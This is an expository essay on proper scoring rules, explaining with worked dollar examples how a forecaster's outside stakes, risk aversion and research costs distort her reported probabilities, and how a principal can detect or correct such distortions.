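# When an Expert's Pay Does Not Reward Honest Forecasts, and How Experts Misreport What They Stand to Gain

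## What a proper scoring rule assumes about the expert

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying or grading a probability forecast under which the forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability she believes. Such formulas date from the early 1950s, and people use them to compare forecasts after the event and to give forecasters a reason to be honest before it. That reason holds for a forecaster who wants a good score and has nothing else to gain or lose from what she says. Many experts do have other interests. An analyst may own shares in the company whose earnings she forecasts, an engineer may want the project she is assessing to go ahead, and a consultant may hope for another contract. A dishonest forecast can lose them a little on the score and gain them more elsewhere, and the person who asked for the forecast often has no reliable list of those gains.

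The *expert* gives the forecast. The *principal* asks for it, pays for it and usually acts on it. The expert's *belief* is the probability p she assigns to the event, and her *report* is the probability r she states. The principal sees r, and later sees whether the event happened, but never sees p. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, uses the same letters and gives a toy example in which the mayor of a small town asks the local weather forecaster how likely rain is next weekend.

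### The quadratic fee and the cost of a lie

A *scoring rule* sets a payment for every combination of report and outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if an expert can never raise her expected score by reporting something other than her true belief. The rule is *strictly proper* if any other report lowers her expected score. Under a rule that is only proper, a false report may have the same expected score as an honest one.

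One strictly proper rule will serve as the example throughout. The principal pays, in dollars,

100[1 − (r − x)²]

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is a rescaled form of the score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The expert receives 100[1 − (1 − r)²] if the event happens and 100[1 − r²] if it does not. She gives the first case probability p and the second 1 − p, so her expected fee is

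100[1 − p(1 − p)] − 100(r − p)².

The report enters only through the last term, which is zero when r equals p and negative otherwise. Lying therefore costs her 100(r − p)² in expectation. Take an expert whose belief is 0.7:

| Report | Fee if the event happens | Fee if it does not | Expected fee | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.70 | $91.00 | $51.00 | $79.00 | $0 |
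| 0.75 | $93.75 | $43.75 | $78.75 | $0.25 |
| 0.90 | $99.00 | $19.00 | $75.00 | $4.00 |
| 1.00 | $100.00 | $0 | $70.00 | $9.00 |

In the table, an expert who shades a forecast by five percentage points loses only 25 cents, so even a modest outside reward can shift the report. A report of 0.5 earns $75 whatever happens, so someone who knows nothing can still collect three quarters of the maximum.

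The quadratic fee can also be described as a sale of tickets. The principal offers a hundred tickets, each worth $2 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, at prices that rise in equal steps from 2 cents to $2. An expert who reports 0.7 is in effect buying the seventy cheapest. If 0.7 is also her belief, each ticket is worth $1.40 to her, and those seventy are exactly the ones that cost no more than that. If she reports 0.9 instead, she buys twenty more tickets that are overpriced by about 20 cents on average, which lowers her expected fee by about $4. The rest of the fee is a flat $100 if the event does not happen, whatever she reports. Gneiting and Raftery give a general result, which they credit to Schervish, that under mild conditions every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a bundle of small bets of this kind. Proper rules differ in how heavily they weight each price, and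 the quadratic fee weights them all equally.

A principal might instead pay $100 if the outcome the expert called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise. An expert whose belief is 0.7 then expects $70 whether she reports 0.51, 0.7 or 1. This rule is proper but not strictly proper on Gneiting and Raftery's definitions, though some forecasters call it improper. An honest report maximizes her expected pay, but so does every other report above one half. The distinction is of little help to the principal, because experts with beliefs of 0.55 and 0.95 can both report 1 without lowering their expected pay, and the principal can't tell them apart. Economists call this *pooling*.

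Another rule that looks just as sensible goes further and can pay the expert less for an honest report. The principal pays $100 times the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened, which is 100r if the event occurs and 100(1 − r) if it does not. At a belief of 0.7, the honest report earns $58 in expectation and a report of 1 earns $70. Gneiting and Raftery find the counterpart of this linear score for continuous quantities improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

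### The shape behind every proper rule

The quadratic fee is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single theorem describes them all. On a graph with the expert's belief on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and her expected payment on the vertical axis, each possible report has its own straight line. Under the quadratic fee, a report of 0.7 pays $51 if the event fails to happen and $91 if it happens, so its line runs from 51 at the left edge to 91 at the right. An expert who knows the rule picks the report whose line is highest at her belief.

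The highest points form a curve, G(p), which shows the most she can expect to be paid at each belief. A curve made from the tops of straight lines can only bend upwards, which is what *convex* means. For the quadratic fee, the curve is 100[1 − p(1 − p)], which is lowest at $75 when p is one half and rises to $100 when p is 0 or 1. The line for a report of 0.7 touches the curve at 0.7 and lies below it elsewhere. At a belief of 0.7, the line for a report of 0.9 is $4 lower, which is what the lie in the table costs her.

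The construction also runs backwards. Take any convex curve G, draw the tangent at r, and pay the expert the height of that tangent at the right edge if the event happens and at the left edge if it does not. In symbols,

payment if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
payment if it does not = G(r) − rG′(r)

where G′ is the slope. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exclusions, the proper rules are exactly the rules of this form, and the strictly proper ones are those whose curve has no straight stretch. The likelier-side rule shows what a straight stretch does. Its curve is a V, one line touches the whole of each arm, and so all reports on that side tie. The linear score fails for a different reason. Its lines cut through the curve of honest payments instead of touching it from below, so at most beliefs some other report's line runs higher.

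*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theorem from John McCarthy's 1956 version, for events with finitely many outcomes, through Hendrickson and Buehler's 1971 extension to the general form in the 2007 version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper. The representation takes its usual name from L. J. Savage's 1971 treatment. McCarthy's paper was titled "Measures of the value of information", and McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that Shannon had put it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*. The title fits because the fee gives an expert a motive to find things out as well as to be candid. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and can do research that will move her to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. She expects $75 without the research and $84 with it, because the expected-fee curve is higher at 0.2 and 0.8 than at 0.5, so she will do the research if it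 costs her less than $9.

### Good's proposal for paying consultants

Brier's score was a way of checking forecasts. The proposal to use such a formula as an incentive goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published as *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), he suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its link with information theory. Gneiting and Raftery trace both the general idea of a proper rule and the logarithmic score to this paper. Under the logarithmic score, the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened. Winkler and Murphy apparently introduced the name "proper" in 1968.

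Good's logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the quadratic fee does. If an expert believes the probability is 0.7, raising her report from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the expected cost of misreporting under the quadratic fee and multiplies it by five under the logarithmic score. If she reports 1 and the event doesn't happen, her loss under the logarithmic score is unlimited, which no real contract could enforce.

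Good had already considered experts with private interests. A blogger's notes on his collected papers, *Good Thinking* (2025), summarise his example of an adviser who recommends that a firm adopt an invention, which then fails. The prospect of such a failure can tempt the adviser to act against the firm's interests. Good's remedy was for the firm to ask the adviser only for probabilities, then make the decision itself and take responsibility for it. This takes some of the blame off the adviser, but he can still influence the decision. If the firm adopts inventions whose reported chance of success is high enough, an adviser who doesn't want this one adopted can report a low number.

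### From the fee to the total payoff

Closing that loophole starts with counting everything the expert gains or loses that depends on her report, on the outcome or on the resulting decision, including the fee. This is her *total payoff*, and any part of it other than the fee is a *stake*. Boutilier likewise adds the payment to the expert's own benefit from the principal's decision, which he calls her inherent utility. The expert maximises the sum, which he calls her net score.

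In his example, the mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall if it is likely. The forecaster has a relative who owns the hall and may pass her a small kickback. Suppose the mayor switches to the hall at a reported probability of 0.5 and the forecaster believes 0.45. To get the ceremony moved to the hall, she has to overstate the chance of rain by five percentage points. That costs her 25 cents under the quadratic fee, so a one-dollar kickback is more than enough. She misreports even though the scoring rule is still strictly proper.

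We should therefore ask whether the expert is in a *proper scoring situation*, meaning one in which her total payoff, as she values it, makes her true belief her best report. A proper fee is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The forecaster's fee is proper, but the kickback makes the situation improper. A principal who knew about the kickback could design a fee that is improper alone but gives a proper total when the two are combined.

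Not every stake does damage. A farmer who expects to lose $1,000 of hay if it rains will lose it whatever she tells the mayor. That loss lowers all her lines on the graph by the same amount at each belief, so the highest line stays the highest. If her employer separately grades her forecasts with another proper rule, the sum of the two rewards is still proper. The harm comes from stakes that vary with her report in a way no proper rule would, or that change how much she values the fee.

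### What has to be true of the expert

Six conditions stand behind the promise that an expert who faces the quadratic fee will report her belief.

A proper scoring rule assumes that the expert cares only about her score. Boutilier observes that the standard models make this assumption, and that it is plainly false in many real uses of forecasts. The expert may have other interests at stake, and not all of them are financial. For example, a member of a hiring committee may misstate the odds that a candidate will take a rival offer because he prefers someone else for the post, a preference that financial records would not show.

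The expert must value money linearly, so that a sure $75 and an even chance of $50 or $100 are equally good to her. The calculation above depends on this because it maximises expected dollars. An expert who dislikes risk will move her report towards 0.5, because a report of 0.5 earns the same fee whatever happens.

A proper scoring rule assumes that the expert's report won't change the outcome or the decision to her benefit. The mayor's forecaster violates the assumption about decisions. An expert who can influence the event after forecasting it violates the one about outcomes. For example, a manager who predicts a late delivery then has no reason to hurry.

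The principal must pay the expert on her own score and not on her rank, since a prize for first place rewards boldness more than accuracy. Even comparing her with a reference forecast can distort her report. Meteorologists often restate a score as a skill score, the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest improvement possible, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the result is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose, for a single event, that the reference forecast is 0.2 and the expert's belief is 0.5. The divisor is sixteen times smaller when the event does not occur, so errors in that case count sixteen times as much, and her best report is about 0.06. Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy's result that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from such hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the distortion is worst when a forecaster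 has made only a few forecasts.

A proper scoring rule assumes that someone verifies the outcome whether or not the event happens. If the principal checks and pays only when it happens, the expert does best to report 1. If the record of the outcome is wrong one time in ten in either direction, an expert with belief 0.9 does best to report 0.82, the probability that the record will show that the event happened. Often the principal cannot observe what she cares about. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, consider a regulator who asks a drug company what fraction of patients a new drug helps. The regulator can test the drug on one random patient, and she pays the company by the quadratic formula on the result. A risk-neutral company then does best to report its true average estimate. With one patient, the regulator cannot elicit anything more, such as how unsure the company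 is. With a second patient she can also elicit the variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to elicit the company's median estimate.

Finally, the expert must understand the rule and trust the principal to apply it. Understanding it can be hard because the penalty for a small error is so slight. An expert who misjudges her best report by five points loses 25 cents and may never notice. If she thinks there is an even chance that the principal will not pay at all, an honest report is still her best one, but her incentive to give it is halved. If she suspects that he will find an excuse not to pay for forecasts he dislikes, she has a reason to tell him what he wants to hear.

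### Misreporting a belief and misreporting a reward

A principal who doubts these conditions can ask the expert what else she stands to gain. Her answer is her *declared stake*, which may differ from her true stake just as r may differ from p. She can make either misreport without the other. The mayor's forecaster might give her honest estimate of rain but not mention her relative, or she might mention the relative and still exaggerate the chance of rain.

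The forecast is also easier to check than the forecaster's account of her kickback. If it rains on half of the weekends to which she gave a 90 per cent chance, the mayor has good evidence that her forecasts are unreliable. But weather records won't reveal the kickback, and the quadratic fee does not penalise her for misreporting it, even though the mayor needs her account of it to correct the forecast. Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets the expert's interest in the decision, and at first assumes that the principal knows that interest exactly. Without this assumption, the principal can no longer ensure a truthful report in general, and Boutilier can only put bounds on how far the expert will stray from the truth and how much the principal will lose. If the forecaster declares a kickback of $5 when the true figure is $50, a payment that offsets $5 leaves her with a $45 incentive to say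 that it will rain.

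## How to work out which report a pay package rewards

If the mayor did know about the kickback, he could work out what his forecaster will report at each belief she might hold. The same calculation works for any pay package. It assumes here that the expert is risk neutral, so that she ranks reports by their expected dollars and nothing else. Write down what she receives for each report r if the event happens, T(r, 1), and if it does not, T(r, 0), counting the fee and every stake. Then weight the two by her belief:

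expected total = p·T(r, 1) + (1 − p)·T(r, 0)

Her best report is the r that makes this sum largest. Finding this r for every belief p gives the *best-report function*, b(p). Under the quadratic fee alone, b(p) = p.

If she may report only whole percentages, T is a table with 101 rows and two columns, and a spreadsheet can find b(p) however many clauses the package has. If T is a smooth formula, it is quicker to find the report where the slope of the expected total is zero. This method misses best reports at 0 or 1 and at the thresholds where a bonus starts, so you also need to compare the expected totals at those points.

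### Three additions to the quadratic fee

An expert who believes the probability is p but reports r loses 100(r − p)² in expected fee. To find the effect of adding something to the fee, we need only compare that loss with what she gains from the addition at each report. The three packages below are examples.

Suppose her employer pays her a salary of $500 and a further $1,000 if the event happens. She expects $500 + $1,000p from these payments whatever she reports, so her best report is still p, as with the farmer's loss of hay. The size of the payments doesn't matter if she is risk neutral, but an expert who dislikes risk might use her report to insure herself against not getting the $1,000.

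Now suppose that a project's promoter pays her k dollars times her report, with k = 20. Each percentage point she adds to the forecast brings in 20 cents. The first point of exaggeration costs her one cent in expected fee, the tenth costs 19 cents and the eleventh costs 21, so she stops at ten. The general formula is

r = p + k/200

and an expert who believes 0.6 reports 0.7, losing $1 on the fee and gaining $2 from the promoter. With a belief above 0.9 she would like to add ten points but runs out of room, so every belief from 0.9 upwards leads to a report of 1. A reward of k = 100 adds fifty points and pools every belief above one half. At k = 200 even an expert who is sure the event will not happen reports that it certainly will.

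The third package gives an expert whose belief is between 0.316 and 0.684 a reason to misreport it, although it looks more like a reward for accuracy. The employer pays a $40 bonus whenever the forecast scores at least 90 out of 100, which requires a report within about 0.316 of the outcome (0 or 1). A report of 0.684 or more therefore wins the bonus if the event happens, a report of 0.316 or less wins it if the event does not happen, and a report in between never wins it. An expert who believes 0.6 gives up 70 cents of expected fee by reporting 0.684 instead, and gains a 60 per cent chance of $40. Reporting 0.316 would cost her more and give her only a 40 per cent chance of the bonus. The best report is 0.684 for any belief between 0.5 and 0.684, and 0.316 for any belief between 0.316 and 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the two reports have the same expected pay.

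| Belief | Fee + salary + outcome payment | Fee + $20 × report | Fee + $40 for a score of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.316 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.684 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.684 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A bonus much smaller than $40 would have the same effect. Moving a report out of the middle of the scale costs an expert the most when their belief is 0.5. They lose $3.38 in expected fee and win the bonus half the time. A $7 bonus adds $3.50 in expectation, which is enough to keep experts from reporting any value in the middle.

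### When the principal can undo the distortion

The promoter's reward distorts nearly every report, but it does little harm to a principal who knows about it, because he can subtract 0.10 from any report below 1 to recover the expert's belief. The best-report function is *invertible* for those reports, meaning that different beliefs lead to different reports. The score bonus leaves many reports honest, but a principal who sees a report of 0.684 learns only that the belief lies somewhere from 0.5 to 0.684, even if he knows exactly how the bonus works.

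Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, give a general correction for stakes that depend on the report. For the quadratic fee used here it becomes

p = r − h′(r)/200

where h(r) is the stake in dollars and h′(r) is its slope at the report. The principal has to know the stake, the report has to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the stake must have a well-defined slope at that point. It need not be a straight line. If the promoter paid $40 times the square of the report, an expert with a belief of 0.3 would report 0.5 and one with a belief of 0.45 would report 0.75, so the exaggeration would grow with the belief. The principal would multiply the report by 0.6. With a straight-line reward and a quadratic score, as Lovén and Tarkoma point out, one published constant corrects the forecast for everybody who uses it.

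A badly designed fee can distort reports even when the expert has no outside stake. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, analyse penalties in which the error is raised to some power a, where the quadratic fee has a = 2. In their formula for a yes-or-no event, the odds the expert reports equal the odds she believes, raised to the power 1/(a − 1). With a = 3, a belief of 0.9, which is odds of nine to one, becomes odds of three to one and a report of 0.75. With a = 1.5, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of about 0.84. The principal can reverse either distortion. If a is 1 or less, however, the expert does best to report 0 or 1, so the principal can learn only which outcome she thinks more likely.

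How much pooling matters depends on what the principal wants the number for. Lovén and Tarkoma study a principal who approves an action if the reported chance of success is high enough. In a dollar version of their running example, suppose approval is worth $9 to the expert and requires a report of at least 0.7. Exaggerating by 0.3 lowers her expected fee by $9, because 100 × 0.3² = 9, so she will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval. She therefore reports 0.7 for any belief from 0.4 to 0.7, and reports lower beliefs honestly. A principal who wants to approve everything with at least a 0.4 chance of success gets exactly the approvals he wants. Pooling is worse for readers who need the number itself, such as the clinician in Lovén and Tarkoma's example who acts on a triage score. If 0.7 can stand for any belief from 0.4 to 0.7, the clinician can't tell which one the expert holds.

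### Rewriting the package so that honesty is best

A principal who knows the total payoff can also remove the expert's reason to misreport. He asks her to state her belief and promises to work out and submit the report that serves her best at that belief. If she states q, she receives whatever the old package paid for that report, b(q). Stating a false belief can only get her a report that was open to her before and that she would not have preferred, so she does at least as well by telling the truth. Economists call this argument the *revelation principle*. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) credits it to Roger Myerson's 1979 work and notes that the new rule pays the same amount in every state as the old one did, so the argument also covers experts who dislike risk.

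For the promoter's reward with k = 20, the principal adds 0.10 to the stated belief. Working through the payments for a belief of up to 0.9 gives

payment if the event happens = quadratic fee for q + $21
payment if it does not = quadratic fee for q + $1

which is the ordinary fee for an honest report plus a payment that depends only on the outcome. Over that range, an expert who inflates every forecast by ten points under the promoter's reward is in the same financial position as one who reports honestly and has a $20 interest in the event. There is a practical catch. The promoter must go on paying for the translated number. If he can see what she told the principal and pays her for that instead, she has every reason to inflate it again.

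Brehmer and Gneiting call this rewriting *properization*. They show that it turns the linear score, under which the expert's best report is 0 or 1, into the likelier-side rule. It leaves a rule that is already proper unchanged, and if the best-report function is one-to-one, the rewritten rule is strictly proper.

The original report does not have to be a probability. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) constructs a proper rule from virtually any decision problem by giving each stated belief the score earned by the best act under that belief. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that any piece of information is worth the same under the resulting rule as in the decision problem. A share analyst who may say only "buy", "hold" or "sell" could instead state a probability and let her employer issue whichever recommendation pays her best at that probability. When the search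 for the best report is too large to carry out exactly, *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) suggests keeping the original rule, asking for the belief and letting the expert look for the best report herself.

The argument fails if no report is best. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, a forecaster states an estimate and a variance, and her penalty is the squared error divided by that variance. Stating a larger variance always lowers her expected penalty, so unless the variance is capped, there is no best report for the principal to submit.

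Rewriting the package also does not separate the beliefs it pooled. Under the promoter's reward, stated beliefs of 0.92 and 0.99 both lead to a report of 1, which pays $120 if the event happens and $20 if it does not. The truth is a best answer in this range, but so is any other number in it, so the principal has to rely on the expert's goodwill to get an honest answer. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) observes that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule breaks such ties in favour of the truth. But this creates a new contract, which somebody has to pay for. It may also stop working if the principal starts to base decisions on the finer answers, because the expert may care far more about those decisions than about the tie-breaking payment.

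In the approval example, the contract can be changed so that the expert reports honestly, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that it would then have to charge the expert $9, the full value of approval, every time the principal approves. The charge stops the exaggeration but leads to the same approvals as before, so a principal who only needs to say yes or no gains nothing from it. He also cannot use it with an expert who has no money to pay it.

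If the principal knows every clause of a pay package, he can compute the best-report function, even if there are a dozen clauses. He can then infer the expert's belief from the report where possible, and see in advance which beliefs he won't be able to tell apart. A single clause he doesn't know about is a bigger problem than eleven complicated ones he does, because it can make these calculations wrong without his noticing.

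### One report with many explanations

Suppose the principal receives a report of 0.70. It fits an expert who believes 0.70 and has no stake. It fits equally well an expert who believes 0.60 and has a promoter paying her $20 times her report. The fee is the same in both cases and so is the number on the page. In fact, with a straight-line reward of unknown size, a report of 0.70 fits any belief at all:

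| Promoter's reward, k | Belief behind a report of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| −$60 | 1.00 |
| −$20 | 0.80 |
| $0 | 0.70 |
| $20 | 0.60 |
| $60 | 0.40 |
| $140 | 0 |

Economists call this an *identification problem* because the report is a single number that depends on two unknowns. Using a different strictly proper rule does not solve it, because an unknown stake would shift reports under that rule too. According to *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010), theorists offer many procedures for recovering a belief from a report but stress that these need strong auxiliary assumptions or "calibrating adjustments". Here the assumption would be a value for k. The principal could ask the expert for it, but would then have reason to doubt the declared stake as well as the forecast.

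A principal who knows only the range of k can still learn something about the expert's belief. If he is sure that k lies between $0 and $20, a report of 0.70 means a belief between 0.60 and 0.70. He can narrow that range by multiplying the fee by ten, so that the same $20 reward moves the report by one percentage point instead of ten. This is expensive, since even an expert who knows nothing can then collect $750 by reporting 0.5.

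He might also look at her record. If her beliefs are well calibrated, events she forecasts at 0.70 will happen 70 per cent of the time when she is honest and 60 per cent of the time when she adds ten points. A conventional test, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accusing an honest expert and an 80 per cent chance of catching one who adds ten points, needs about 140 such forecasts. For an exaggeration of five points, it needs about 530. Lovén and Tarkoma give the general rule that the number of outcomes required grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration.

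Even a long record of forecasts that run too high does not show whether an expert is responding to her pay or is honest but overconfident, because both would produce the same record. The difference may not matter to a principal who only wants to correct the next forecast, provided that the expert's stake stays the same. If a promoter pays her only for forecasts about his own project, her record on other subjects will make her forecast about that project look more trustworthy than it is.

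Another explanation for the 0.70 is that the expert has the stake but has not worked out how to respond to it. Nelson and Bessler (1989) paid laboratory subjects by an improper rule after screening them for linear utility over the range of rewards. Over many periods the subjects behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced ones sometimes failed to exploit the rule at first. So the best-report function probably predicts a practised forecaster's reports better than a new one's, and a principal who subtracts ten points from a newcomer's forecast may be correcting an exaggeration the newcomer never made.

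### Paying for research

The calculation so far has taken the expert's belief as given, but forming it often takes time or money. She has already spent these by the time she reports, so they don't affect her best report, but they do affect whether she has anything worth reporting. The research described earlier, which moves a belief of 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8, raises her expected fee by $9, from $75 to $84. If the research costs her $12, she skips it and honestly reports 0.5. Liu and Saona make the same point about proper rules in general, which make the truth the best thing to report but may pay too little for the expert to go and find it.

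Proper rules differ a good deal in how much research they encourage. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) model an expert who must forecast a toss of a biased coin and can first make practice tosses at a fixed price each. Some strictly proper rules lead her to make more tosses than others, and they derive an index that ranks rules by her remaining error when tosses are cheap. Increasing the fee also strengthens the incentive to do research. Doubling the quadratic fee doubles the reward for the research above to $18, enough to cover the $12 cost. The principal can then deduct $75 from the doubled fee, so that an expert who does no research expects no more than before. But an expert who reports 0.8 would owe him $3 if the event failed to happen, and many real contracts do not let the principal collect from the expert.

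Stakes can also weaken or strengthen the motive for research. The promoter's $20 leaves the reward for this research at exactly $9, because it adds an amount that rises in a straight line with her belief, and research does not change her belief on average. The $40 score bonus raises the reward to about $24. She wins the bonus half the time without research and four times out of five with it. The bonus distorts forecasts in the middle of the scale, but it also gives her a strong reason to do research that moves her belief away from the middle.

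Liu and Saona report a result of Li and colleagues (2025) for a risk-neutral expert whose payments must stay between fixed limits. The rule that rewards research most strongly has a V-shaped expected-payment curve, with its point at the belief she starts from. For an expert who starts at 0.5, with payments between $0 and $100, that is the likelier-side rule. She expects $50 without the research and $80 with it, so she will do it at any cost up to $30. But this rule pays the same for every report on the same side of one half, so it gives her no reason to report her exact belief. If the principal instead pays nine tenths of the likelier-side rule and one tenth of the quadratic fee, the reward for research is $27.90 and honesty is strictly best, although a five-point lie on the same side of one half costs her only two and a half cents on average.

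To choose the right scale, the principal needs to know what research costs the expert. Clemen (2002), in *Incentive Contracts and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, sets out conditions under which a strictly proper rule leads an expert to gather the amount of information that is best for the principal. He finds that the principal must know a great deal about her costs to design it. An illustration shows why. An engineer must forecast whether a machine will fail on its next run. She starts with every failure rate equally likely and decides in advance how many test runs to pay for. Under a quadratic fee she will buy the following number:

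| Maximum fee | Tests bought at $0.50 each | Tests bought at $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4 | 2 |
| $400 | 10 | 6 |
| $800 | 14 | 10 |

A principal who wants ten tests and believes they cost 50 cents each sets the maximum at $400. If they really cost $1, he gets six. If he believes they cost $1 when they really cost 50 cents, he sets the maximum at $800, gets fourteen tests, and pays about twice as much as he needed to. He cannot detect either mistake from the report, because the expert reports honestly in every case. Clemen suggests this is a reason to keep experts in-house rather than hire outside consultants, presumably because an employer can observe more of what the work costs.

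The expert knows her costs, but she may keep them private or overstate them to get a better contract. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014) raises this objection to Clemen's approach and proposes an auction in which the principal doesn't need to ask about costs. The principal announces a proper rule whose expected payment equals the value of the forecast to him. Each expert bids the most she would give up to get the contract. The highest bidder wins, and the principal deducts the second-highest bid from her pay. If one expert could produce $50 of value after her research costs and another $30, the first wins, keeps $20, and leaves the principal with $30. Neither expert can gain by bidding more or less than the value she could produce after costs, and neither has to reveal the costs themselves.

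Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues propose a two-stage mechanism for a principal who needs a forecast of some minimum precision. It first elicits the experts' true costs and selects the expert who can reach that precision at the lowest cost. It then pays her by a strictly proper rule, scaled so that she gains by doing the work.

The auction works because each expert's bid reflects only what she can earn from the fee and what the research costs her. An expert with a hidden stake will also count what the promoter will pay her. She can then outbid a better forecaster, and the contract may go to the person with the most to gain from misreporting.

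## Risk aversion and stakes in the event being forecast

The experts so far have cared only about their expected pay. An expert who dislikes risk also cares how much her pay varies with the outcome, and under the quadratic fee it varies unless she reports 0.5. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. An honest report pays her $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, which is $81.25 on average. If she dislikes risk enough, she would rather report 0.5 and receive $75 for certain.

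### Why a cautious expert moves towards 50 per cent

Economists model risk aversion with a *utility function* in which each extra dollar is worth less to the expert than the last. A convenient one is exponential utility, u(w) = −exp(−aw), where w is her money and a larger a means she is more risk-averse. With a = 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth as much to her as a certain $38. The analyst prefers the certain $75 to the honest report only if a is above about 0.023, and at that level the same gamble is worth $26 to her.

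She does best by reporting a number between 0.75 and 0.5. With a = 0.023 her best report is about 0.63, and with a = 0.01 it is about 0.68. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that a risk-averse expert with no outside stake in a yes-or-no event reports a number strictly between her belief and one half, unless her belief is 0, one half or 1. The more risk averse she is, the closer her report is to one half. This holds for a wide class of strictly proper rules, including the quadratic and the logarithmic.

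Their proof rests on a condition that also covers the harder cases below:

reported odds = believed odds × (value of an extra dollar if the event happens ÷ value of an extra dollar if it does not)

An expert who thinks the event is likely has arranged to be paid more if it happens. An extra dollar is worth less to her in that case, so the ratio is below one and she reports lower odds than she believes.

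A principal can dilute a promoter's reward by multiplying the fee by ten, but with exponential utility a larger fee makes the shading worse. For a belief of 0.75 and a = 0.01, the expert reports 0.74 if the maximum fee is $10, 0.68 if it is $100 and 0.55 if it is $1,000. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the direction of this effect depends on how the expert's caution changes with the sums involved, and for one standard family of utility functions the size of the fee makes no difference. Adding a flat payment to the fee can reduce the shading if the expert grows less cautious as she gets richer, but it has no effect with exponential utility.

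With more than two possible outcomes, the expert brings the ratios between the probabilities closer to one, but she need not move each probability towards an equal share. In one of their examples she gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, and she reports about 0.35 for the first, which moves it from below one third to above it. This kind of shading can lead a principal to choose the worse of two projects. Suppose each project can fail, succeed at home or succeed abroad, and both kinds of success are worth the same to him. For one project the expert thinks all three outcomes are equally likely and says so. For the other she thinks the probability is 0.67 for success at home, zero for success abroad and 0.33 for failure. The second project is slightly less likely to fail, but she shades her forecast and reports a chance of failure of perhaps 0.38. A principal who believes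 her numbers picks the first. He could have avoided the mistake by asking only whether each project would fail, because with two outcomes shading never reverses the order of an expert's forecasts.

### Fitting the fee to the expert's caution

A principal who knows the expert's utility function can correct for it in advance. He takes a proper rule, treats its payments as amounts of utility and pays the dollars that produce them. For exponential utility, Liu and Saona replace each payment s by exp(−as), which falls as the payment rises, so the expert wants the transformed amount to be small. The theorem about convex curves then applies upside down, so a rule is proper for her exactly when the straight lines drawn from the transformed payments touch a positive, downward-bending curve from above.

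For a = 0.01, one such fee with payments between $0 and $100 is

payment = −100 ln(1 − 0.632[1 − (r − x)²])

The analyst who believes 0.75 now gets about $90 or $32 for an honest report, depending on the outcome, and $64 for certain if she reports 0.5. The honest report is worth about $72 to her, and no other report is worth more. But the fee suits only her attitude to risk. A risk-neutral expert with the same belief would report about 0.87. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that any measurement of a person's risk aversion is noisy, and that even a person's mood can change how risk-averse they are. They also point out that the linear score, which leads a risk-neutral expert to report 0 or 1, makes the truth the best report for someone with logarithmic utility.

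A principal who doesn't know the expert's risk aversion might look for a rule that is proper for every degree of it. Liu and Saona show that only two kinds exist in their exponential model, apart from some freedom in what the rule pays for reports of exactly 0 and 1. In one, the payment doesn't depend on the report. The other is the likelier-side rule, though its two payments need not be $100 and nothing. With fixed payments in money, the principal can therefore learn only whether the expert's belief is above or below one half.

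The likelier-side rule also shows that risk aversion need not discourage research. Suppose the rule pays $100 or nothing, and research will move the expert's probability from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75. In Liu and Saona's calculation, a risk-neutral expert would pay up to $25 for that research. A mildly risk-averse expert would pay up to about $26.30, because the research also reduces the uncertainty in her payment. As risk aversion becomes extreme, the amount falls towards zero.

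### An investment that pays if the event happens

Now give the expert an investment worth K dollars if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Her report cannot change its value. If she were risk neutral she would ignore it, as the farmer ignored her hay. With exponential utility, the expected utility of a report r is

−p · exp(−a[K + 100(1 − (1 − r)²)]) − (1 − p) · exp(−a · 100(1 − r²))

Setting the slope to zero gives

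p(1 − r) · exp(−a[K + 100(1 − (1 − r)²)]) = (1 − p)r · exp(−a · 100(1 − r²))

The fee is larger by 100(2r − 1) when the event happens than when it does not, so this rearranges to

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp(−a[K + 100(2r − 1)])

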